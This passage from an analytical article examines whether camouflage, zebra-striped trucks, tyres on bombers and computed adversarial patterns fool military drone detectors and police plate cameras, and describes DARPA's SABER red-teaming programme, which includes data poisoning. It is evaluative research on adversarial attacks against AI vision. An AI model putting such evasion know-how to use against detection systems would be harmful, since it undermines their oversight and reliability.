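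The purpose of the tyres is less certain. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that use image matching. Such a missile compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of its target as it approaches. Tyres would change the look of the wings, so the two pictures might no longer match. The War Zone said it was unknown how effective this is. According to Business Insider, other observers thought the tyres might be physical shields. Photographs can't settle the question, because the tyres would look the same in either case, and they could serve both purposes.

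The image-matching explanation seemed to gain official support in September 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), mentioned tyres on aircraft at a public event. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as confirmation of what Russia was doing. Newdick (2026) repeated this in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*.

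The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), does not support that reading. Moore was explaining why military users need to be able to retrain image software quickly, and gave a "classic unclassified example" in which someone puts tyres on a plane's wings and "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage she named no country, gave no figures and did not mention missiles. She was discussing software that helps people sift through imagery, which works differently from a seeker that compares the view with a stored picture.

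Moore probably had the Russian bombers in mind. In an earlier joint interview with DefenseScoop, *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, CENTCOM's chief data officer, Michael Foster, described Russians putting tyres on a strategic bomber, and Moore called it the best and most tangible example of the problem. But Foster was describing an image he said had been "in the media", and he called defeating AI the "presumed point" of the tyres. The press may therefore have treated the officials' remarks as confirmation of an idea the officials had got from the press.

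Neither conversation drew on Russian plans or the results of Ukrainian attacks, so neither confirms Russia's intent or shows that the tyres protected anything. Moore did claim that computer vision has a general weakness. Her job involved testing computer vision models with their military users, so her claim deserves some weight even though she gave no numbers.

Russia's other measures at its airfields fit the image-matching explanation. They include outlines of fighter jets painted on the ground. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, considered it likely that these were decoys meant to fool attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft shapes (*Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, RUSI, January 2024). This too is an inference from pictures, but it makes it a little more plausible that Russian commanders were worried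 about image recognition.

### Striped trucks and the Hornet drone

The first reports of striped trucks appeared at the end of May 2026. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a report of 30 May about a single KamAZ truck. By 1 June, Newdick had seen images of KamAZ and Ural trucks painted in two patterns, one of roughly straight, zebra-like stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the white was painted over black or over the usual dark green.

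Russian sources stated the purpose of the stripes, so the inference is stronger than it was for the bombers. A military blogger called them an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Another named the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian news site www1.ru, gave the same explanation and added that nobody had yet reported how well the paint worked. None of these sources is an official statement by the Russian army, though, and the bloggers may also have been guessing.

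The timing fits, since the Hornet, which has a wingspan of about two metres, had been in use since the spring. According to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026), by mid-May Ukraine had so many Hornets searching for supply trucks behind the front that they sometimes crossed paths.

Accounts differ on which part of the Hornet's flight the paint is supposed to disrupt. The blogger who named the drone said it uses AI-assisted targeting in the final phase. Newdick assumes the paint is meant to work earlier, while the drone is searching for a target without a pilot's help. Newdick's assumption makes more sense, because a tracker doesn't need to recognise the truck to follow it, and bold stripes may make it easier to follow.

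It is also unclear how much the Hornet searches for targets on its own. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* summarises reporting by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, in which some experts suggested that the drone might be able to find and strike targets autonomously. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, replied that a human always authorises the strike. The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, which the operator then confirms or adjusts, and one operator may supervise several drones. That operator might never look closely at a truck the software missed, so the paint could help the truck even though a human makes the final decision.

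### What dazzle paint did at sea

Most reports compare the trucks with "dazzle" camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to reduce shipping losses to German submarines. A torpedo takes time to arrive, so a submarine's crew had to aim at where the ship would be. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told France 24 that crews estimated a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow. Large shapes in contrasting colours left the ship visible but made those cues harder to read, so the crew were more likely to aim at the wrong place.

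A drone can correct its course until impact, so a poor first estimate of a truck's heading matters much less than it did for a submarine aiming at a ship. The stripes have to stop software from recognising the truck, which naval dazzle never had to do. Any success dazzle had against submarines is therefore very weak evidence that stripes protect trucks from drones.

### Would the stripes fool a drone?

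Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, made the best-known case for the paint in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). He argued that the paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, meaning that they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that this could matter for Russian trucks in particular because many of them share the same camouflage and markings, which a model learns along with the vehicle's shape. Neither Humphreys nor De Cubber reported testing a detector on a striped truck, so the laboratory's headline presents an expectation as a result.

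Other specialists thought the answer depended on the drone's equipment. Branka Marijan, of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares, agreed that an unusual pattern might match nothing in the training data. But Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, and Marijan expected the paint to offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher whose comments also appear in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), added that the paint might reduce the truck's thermal signature, or that Russia might combine it with thermal camouflage, though nobody outside the Russian army seems to know whether it does.

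Several Russian bloggers doubted that the paint would work. One said that breaking up a truck's silhouette was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though only combat would show whether it did. Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, quoted Kirill Fedorov, who pointed out that the paint is useless when a person is flying the drone, and the channel Two Majors, which joked that it would help only if the truck were driving "in a herd of zebras". These bloggers support the Russian war effort, so they had no obvious reason to play down the paint's effect, but they had no known access to the Hornet's software.

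On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the paint. *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "will not prevent us in any way from burning this equipment". Kolesnyk would know more than anyone else quoted here about what Ukrainian drones hit. But he gave no strike figures, and an officer who had noticed the paint working would have had good reason not to say so.

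Humphreys was talking about software that has never seen a striped truck, while Kolesnyk was talking about whether Ukrainian forces can destroy one. Both could be right if pilots, thermal cameras or repeated looks make up for what the software misses. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) notes that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones. A pilot would find a black-and-white truck on a green verge easier to spot than an ordinary one, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera.

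Two Majors also described what seems to be the only public test of the striped trucks. The channel asked Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which are general AI assistants, to identify a striped truck, and reported that they did so easily and also recognised that it was camouflaged. This shows that the stripes leave plenty of evidence of a truck in the picture, but it is a poor test of whether they would fool a drone. A general assistant runs on large computers and can spend several seconds on one image, whereas a drone's detector has to process video on a small computer. The channel also gave no result for the same truck in plain paint. It asserted that the Hornet's simpler vision system would identify the truck too, but did not test a Hornet.

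Footage of drones striking striped trucks would show that the paint does not always work, which nobody disputes. It would not show how often the paint works, because drone units publish their hits and not the trucks they flew past. No public trial or strike record appears to compare striped trucks with plain ones on the same roads.

### Unfamiliar paint without a computed pattern

The stripes could confuse a detector even if nobody computed them. Unlike the designer of an adversarial pattern, someone painting white stripes by hand gets no feedback from a detector. They can only make the truck look unlike the training images and hope that the detector's score falls. The published accounts of the trucks all describe broken outlines and unfamiliar appearance, and none offers evidence that Russian engineers computed the design. Hand painting would also explain why the patterns differ, although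 an army might vary them on purpose.

The earlier example of a three-class detector shows how stripes could raise or lower a truck's score. The detector gave a plain truck a probability of 0.80 for "military truck" and a box confidence of 0.765, so the score was about 0.61. Suppose stripes reduce the class probability to 0.50, with the rest divided between "civilian car" and "tank", but also make the truck stand out against the grass, which raises the box confidence to 0.85. The score for "military truck" falls to about 0.43, and with a threshold of 0.50 the system reports nothing.

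A detector whose only class is "vehicle" cannot mistake a truck for another class. It could score the same striped truck at 0.85, compared with 0.765 for the plain one, in which case the paint would have made the truck easier to find. Nobody outside Ukraine's drone programme and its suppliers knows which kind of detector the Hornet carries.

In the Adelaide researchers' digital tests on cars, random patterns lowered a detector's scores, though by much less than computed patterns did. This makes it plausible that stripes have some effect, but it also suggests the effect would be unreliable, because an untuned pattern could work well against one version of a detector but fail against the next.

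### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to have "a brief shelf life", because developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. The army using the paint could then change it, and the developers would have to retrain the model again. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts expected any vivid pattern to have a similarly short life. Kahn also thought Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the trucks.

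Which side gains depends largely on timing. Suppose Ukraine needs n days to notice a new pattern and r days to retrain the model and install it on its drones, while Russia changes the pattern every c days. If each new pattern fools the old model completely, the share of time for which the paint works is

(n + r) / c

up to a maximum of 1. With three days to notice, seven to retrain and a new pattern every 30 days, the paint works a third of the time. If retraining takes 180 days, it works all the time, because the next pattern arrives long before the update does.

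Those two retraining times are close to real ones. In 2024, Moore complained about models that developers updated only about twice a year, while adversaries covered things with tarpaulins or switched vehicles. CENTCOM wanted tools that would let its own staff build a new model in seven days or less. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a colleague, Kate Bondar, who studies AI in the war in Ukraine, as saying that Russian tactics change every week and the models have to keep up. Brave1's spokesperson said that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers adapt, but did not say how quickly.

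Newdick used Moore's remarks to suggest that programmers might spend "inordinate amounts of time" on new patterns for little gain. Moore did say this about computer vision, but she was criticising a six-month cycle. Her remedy was to let users label new images themselves and retrain the model at once.

The formula overstates the painter's advantage in two ways. First, it leaves out that an army has to repaint hundreds of trucks and gets no notice when the enemy's software changes, so some trucks will keep a pattern that no longer works. Second, it assumes that each update deals with only one pattern. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly on simulated scenes, so they don't have to wait for photographs of every new design. If they put many different paint schemes on simulated trucks, the model might learn to rely more on shape and less on colour. Newdick thinks it is unclear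 how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome, and there are no public results from Ukraine that show this.

### When the stripes become a target

Retraining could also leave a striped truck worse off than a plain one. As Newdick points out, developers could train a drone to search for the stripes themselves. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a striped vehicle would be "confirmed hostile by default".

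Marijan warned that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may start to report lookalikes, including civilian vehicles with logos and buildings with printed designs. The trucks Ukraine is hunting travel well behind the front, on roads civilians also use, so Newdick's assumption that nothing else looks striped may not hold there.

In an invented example, a road carries 20 striped military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, of which 20 have bold stripes or large lettering. The retrained detector flags 18 of the military trucks and five of the civilian vehicles, so about 22% of its stripe alerts are for civilian vehicles. If the army then repaints its trucks without stripes and nobody updates the detector, the detector will still flag the five civilian vehicles, and all its stripe alerts will be wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by including decorated civilian vehicles in the training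 images and removing the rule once the stripes disappear. An operator who checks each alert could also catch the error if the image is clear enough and there is time to look.

Russia may have moved on from stripes quite quickly, at least in some places. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* relays a claim by Krymskyi Veter, a project that monitors Crimea, that the army was using more civilian-looking vehicles on its supply routes. An army might prefer a civilian disguise even if the stripes had worked against software, because the disguise can fool a pilot as well as a detector, so the change doesn't show that the stripes failed. The monitors noted that the change coincided with restrictions on freight traffic after repeated drone attacks. The disguises are more dangerous than the stripes for people driving real civilian trucks,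 because they give Ukrainian drone operators a reason to doubt what an ordinary lorry is carrying.

### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

The most recent case is civilian, but it is the only one of the three in which somebody tested a computed pattern on a camera in commercial use. Flock makes roadside cameras that read number plates, and American police forces use them to search for vehicles. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project meant to let people "opt out of being tracked". According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the project's patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. Donut Media planned to release its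 video some weeks later.

Swearingen's program improves its patterns by testing them on detection software. He says he has run about 31 million tests in a year. An army facing an unfamiliar drone cannot run comparable tests on that drone's software.

Most of that testing took place on open-source models. Swearingen says the program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 of the detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems "associated with" Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it could mean either that one pattern defeats all 11 models or that different patterns defeat different models. Only the first would suggest that the design might also work on a twelfth. A company that starts from an open model may also have trained it further on its own images, which could make a pattern computed on the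 public version less effective. Tsui (2026) writes more cautiously, in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, that the patterns can hinder "some" surveillance algorithms.

The drive past the real camera is therefore the important part of the demonstration, but it has the fewest public details. "Effective" could mean that the software didn't report a car at all, got the make or colour wrong, or failed to read the plate. If the camera has read the plate, police can still trace the car, even if the software has misjudged everything else about it. The camera also keeps recording, so a person who watches the footage will easily notice the Toyota.

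To show that the computed design made the difference, Swearingen would need to drive the same car past the same camera several times with the pattern, without it, and with an equally busy design that was not computed. Success on 11 models in a laboratory can't replace those runs, because patterns in the desert trial worked on screen but failed outdoors.

Even a clear success would have limited military relevance. A roadside camera sees each car at close range, from a fixed height and over a small range of angles. These conditions suit a printed pattern far better than a drone's changing view. Flock could disclose which software the camera was running and what it recorded as the Toyota passed. It is unclear whether the company accepts or disputes Swearingen's result.

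## Why outsiders cannot check most claims

Like Flock, an army could settle many disputes by publishing what its software reported, but it has stronger reasons than Flock not to. So outsiders have to rely on photographs, edited footage and statements from people with a stake in the answer.

### What the public record leaves out

The models and their data are usually secret. Kraus writes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, and that its budget is classified. Manson's history of the project relies on hundreds of interviews, and Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether some officials gave her a curated view. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, ask how well AI performs on the battlefield and say that key details of its use in Iran remain largely hidden.

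Outsiders cannot correct a figure that changes as people repeat it unless they have the underlying data. Nordot reports that Bloomberg's 2024 comparison of soldiers and Maven was about tanks, and that the software did worst in snow. Air Force Times gives the same two main figures for "objects", compares Maven with human analysts instead of soldiers, and says accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times claim is much broader, and only the Pentagon's data could show whether it is right.

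Outsiders also seldom know which version of the software a figure describes, or where the military was using it. *Point, click, destroy*, summarising Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Updates can also change performance, and drone makers need not announce them, so a report that a drone missed a striped truck in June is weak evidence of how the same type of drone would perform in September.

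Failed attempts are rarely counted. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. But he did not say how many targets there were or how the missed ones were counted. A proper count would require both the drone's reports, which its owner has, and the enemy's knowledge of which trucks were on the road.

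Strike footage can't show whether painting stripes on trucks protects them from drones, because it leaves out the trucks that weren't hit. Suppose a drone unit publishes every hit it makes in a month, 30 on striped trucks and 90 on plain ones. If 100 striped and 300 plain trucks used the road, the drones hit 30% of each and the paint made no difference. If there were 150 striped trucks and still 300 plain ones, the drones hit only 20% of the striped trucks, and the paint may have saved about 15. The videos would be the same in both cases. In practice, a unit also chooses which hits to publish, and may favour striped trucks because they make better propaganda.

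Statements from the two armies don't help much either. An army whose drones keep missing painted trucks might call the paint useless to hide that it works, but it would say the same if the paint really were useless. The army that owns the trucks might praise paint that doesn't work to make the enemy waste time retraining its models, or keep quiet about paint that does.

### Why a missed truck looks the same whatever the cause

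When a detector misses a truck, the operator sees an empty road. Snow, poor training data or an adversarial pattern can cause this, and the detector's confidence score may not indicate the error.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* covers a failure that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental targeting program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its answers. Simpson blamed the training data. If the missiles had belonged to an enemy and carried odd paint, an outside observer could easily have attributed the errors to the paint.

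Investigators could tell these causes apart if they had the original footage, the exact model and all its scores, including those below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the system reports neither a truck that scores 0.48 nor one that scores 0.02, but the first is a near miss, while the second suggests a more serious problem.

| Possible cause | What the records would show | Test that would help confirm it |
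|---|---|---|
| Snow, haze or distance | Low scores for every vehicle in view | Film a plain vehicle in the same conditions |
| Poor training data | Clear images, but low scores for plain vehicles in this place or from this angle | Retrain with suitable images, then test on new footage of plain vehicles |
| Adversarial pattern | Low scores for the patterned vehicle but not for plain ones beside it | Film the same vehicle plain, with the pattern, and with an equally bold design that nobody computed |
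| Backdoor | Low scores only when a particular object or mark is present | Remove the object, and run the footage through a separately trained model |
| Lost link or human error | The detector found the truck | Compare its output with what reached the operator and what the operator did |

The causes of a recognition failure can overlap. Painted stripes may fool a system only because its training data contained no striped trucks, in which case better data would make the stripes ineffective. Records that could help identify the cause may also be lost, because an attack drone destroys its onboard computer on impact and jamming can cut off the video feed to the operator.

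### How many trucks a fair comparison needs

Even with honest counts, a small comparison can mislead. Suppose drones normally hit 30% of the trucks on a road, and an analyst wants to know whether paint cuts this to 20%. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, which statisticians call the 5% significance level. The analyst also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is called 80% power. The approximate number of trucks needed in each group is

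n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 painted trucks and 290 plain ones.

With only 20 painted trucks and 20 plain ones, the expected result would be four hits on the painted trucks and six on the plain ones. If the paint did nothing and the true hit rate was 30% for both groups, the painted trucks would still have at least two fewer hits about 30% of the time.

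Small effects take much more data to detect than large ones. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 trucks in each group, while detecting a fall from 30% to 5% would take about 32. An army with good records would probably notice quite soon if paint made its trucks almost invisible to drones, but it could miss a modest benefit for months.

These numbers are correct only if each truck's fate is independent of the others', but trucks in a convoy share the same road, weather and drones. If they travel in fives, and the correlation between the fates of trucks in the same convoy is 0.3 (where 1 means identical), the analyst needs 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2 times as many trucks, or about 640 in each group.

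The two groups also have to be comparable. An army might paint the trucks that drive closest to the front, where there are more drones. The painted trucks would then suffer heavier losses even if the paint helped. The best remedy is to choose at random which trucks to paint, but an army at war may not want to leave half its trucks unprotected for a trial.

### What researchers use instead

Researchers without access to military systems use public substitutes, but the public sets of military images are small or narrow. The Dutch overlay experiments used videos of only nine vehicles, and *AutoDetect* had fewer than 1,500 images. A model that does well on intact vehicles can still fail on vehicles damaged in war. Manson's book reports that Maven's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

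Armed forces also lack some of the images they need. They may have plenty of overhead footage but very little from other angles, and Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians. They increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images. This makes simulation a more reasonable stand-in for some military training, but a simulated truck still can't show how real paint looks under mud and in changing light.

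Civilian detectors are easier to obtain, and an army may well have started from one. However, a detector can be less accurate on the same kind of object in a different image collection. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a classifier trained on cars from one public collection was 57% accurate on that collection but only 36% accurate on another. The study used an older kind of model, so the drop may differ today. But both collections contained ordinary cars, and the gap between civilian photographs and secret drone footage could be larger.

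Successful attacks are probably also published more often than failed ones. If 20 teams tested a pattern that had no effect, about one would still find a statistically significant difference by chance, and that team would have the most exciting paper to submit. RAND's researchers suspected this kind of selection when they could not reproduce some published attacks. The failed trial in the Mojave is valuable partly because few teams publish a failure in such detail.

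### The network that learned the weather

In a well-known story about how military image recognition can go wrong, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every test photograph correctly, then failed on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that all the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

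*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through dozens of retellings and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks appeared in the sunny or the cloudy photos. None cites an original report. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI research, called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out of a book published the same year.

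The likely origin is an audience question at a 1960s talk. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled a speaker in Los Angeles describing a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim, but he did not say that anyone had checked.

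The speaker may have been describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal wrote in 1991 that it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. Related research from the same period removed overall brightness from the photographs, so the system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story. The link between Fredkin's question and this project is a plausible guess. If it is right, secrecy kept the researchers from publishing results that could have answered him.

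The tank story is in the AI Incident Database, which Apruzzese and colleagues searched for computed attacks. The database lists it as "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", with *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* attached as a report. A search of public incidents can therefore return a failure that probably never happened and miss real ones that armies kept secret.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that failures of this kind can't be very common, since people would otherwise cite real examples instead of an old fiction. Simpson's missile program and the Maven models that did badly in the Philippines are real examples. In both cases, a model did much worse on images unlike those it had learned from, though neither failure depended on the weather.

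### The Marines and the cardboard box

The second story is much better supported. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of a robot so its developers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Scharre's source as saying "not a single one got detected." Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped.

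Scharre's source was Phil Root, an Army officer who managed Squad X, the DARPA programme that ran the test. Root was in a position to know what happened and had no obvious reason to make the programme look bad. DARPA partly confirmed the account. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), which drew on excerpts from the book posted on Twitter, quotes a spokesperson who said the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test. The spokesperson said detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures.

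The date of the test with the box is uncertain. DARPA (2018) describes a week of tests at Twentynine Palms, California, in which Marine squads used autonomous vehicles to detect threats, and DARPA (2019) describes a later field test at the same base. It is unclear whether either was the test with the box.

The public accounts also leave out how often the robot detected Marines who approached normally that day. Without that number, nobody can say how much the disguises helped. The test suggests that a detector trained on people walking can miss people who move or look different, which is a problem of training data. None of the Marines used a computed pattern. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about the systems of 2026.

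### SABER, a test on military machines

DARPA set up the SABER programme because the battlefield risk is unknown, and designed it to produce much better evidence. According to the agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a red team will attack existing autonomous machines in realistic battlefield settings.

Bastian (2025) describes two exercises in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In the first, an uncrewed ground vehicle tries to cross rough terrain while a red team works to slow it down. The vehicle may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the second, a rotary-wing drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission with an ordinary camera and possibly a thermal one. The red team can combine physical objects with hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack affects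 the AI. Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment takes at least seven days. The attackers will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last presumably meaning they know even less than in a black-box attack. They must consider several sensors at once, and DARPA will also test poisoned training data. Comparing attacks on the same machine at different levels of access could show how much an army gains by keeping its model secret, which earlier studies have measured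 only on civilian models.

SABER scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. In an invented example, a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, R is 2. A better attack that slows the vehicle to 8 km/h raises R to 2.5.

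DARPA wants R to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise. The red team could achieve part of that increase by making the same attack cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further. Outsiders could therefore learn little about the vehicle's vulnerability from a published R unless DARPA also published the speeds.

Companies began to announce contracts in 2026. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract, and Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract that includes physical attacks and field tests. HigherGov (2026) lists a third, worth up to $4.7 million, which runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, and BidPulsar names Lockheed Martin as the holder. Some of the publicity describes the work as protection, but DARPA's FAQ says the programme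 aims to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the machines' owners.

If the programme began in February 2026 and spent the planned four months on preparation, the ground vehicle exercise started in June, and up to three of its experiments could have taken place by early December. The drone exercise would start in March 2027. No SABER results appear to be public yet.

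商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026) ("Pentagon tests human-machine combat vehicles") describes a DARPA trial of four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. One vehicle found a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. A human then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. The report does not mention SABER or any attempt to fool the vehicles, though the trial could easily be mistaken for such an experiment. It also gives no detection rate.

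The public may never see SABER's main results. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Even if published, the results would not settle much of the debate, because slowing a self-driving vehicle is different from hiding a truck from a detector, and SABER's two exercises don't involve face matchers.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The main argument for secrecy is that published test results would give an enemy feedback it lacks, by showing which painted patterns fool the system and which fail. The danger would last until every drone had been updated, which may take months. Details of the model would also help, since an attacker who knows the design can build a closer substitute for testing attacks.

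These reasons for secrecy are weaker when the question is only whether anyone has run a test. Secrecy can hide the fact that a system was never tested, as well as the fact that it did badly. According to Bastian's slides, AI red-teaming under operational conditions did not exist in the US Department of Defense in March 2025, and the department had no test site for it and no proper guidelines for certifying red teams.

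Those who oversee the military may not get answers either. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. More than 120 members of the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target. Air Force Times reported later in March that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites Los Angeles Times reporting that points to failures in ageing target databases. Nothing suggests that anyone deceived the software. But the case shows that internal records can distinguish a database failure from a recognition error, and that the public may learn of those records only through leaks.

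Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the military could control the technology's capacity for error "rather well", and said this needed continual testing. Such an assurance would be more convincing if outsiders knew who had tested the system, on how many vehicles and in what conditions.

An army could publish a test's design and number of trials while keeping the patterns, thresholds and model secret. It could also release error rates after retiring a version of the system, or let independent testers with security clearances confirm its figures. NIST already publishes error rates for commercial face matchers without publishing the models. A military would take a greater risk by publishing error rates, because an enemy could learn something even from an overall miss rate, but it would learn very little from the number of trials or the testers' independence.

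### A scale from anecdote to repeated test

The scale below ranks evidence by how much it can show about a fielded system. Articles that repeat the same remark by one officer count as one piece of evidence. A careful study can be worth more than a careless one a row or two further down.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote or photograph | Striped trucks in Russia and Ukraine | Somebody tried something |
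| First-hand account without full data | Root on the Marines and the robot | A failure happened at least once |
| Digital test on a public model | Patches pasted on to aircraft in satellite images | The weakness exists in that model |
| Physical test on a public model, with controls | A car filmed plain, with a computed pattern and with random paint | The pattern works on that model in those conditions |
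| Controlled test on a complete system | A commercial face recognition camera and five volunteers | The attack can work on a real product |
| Test on a fielded military system, with a known version, enough trials and a plain comparison | None public | How often the attack works on that version |
| The same test repeated by independent teams, in other conditions and after updates | None public | Whether the result lasts and applies more widely |
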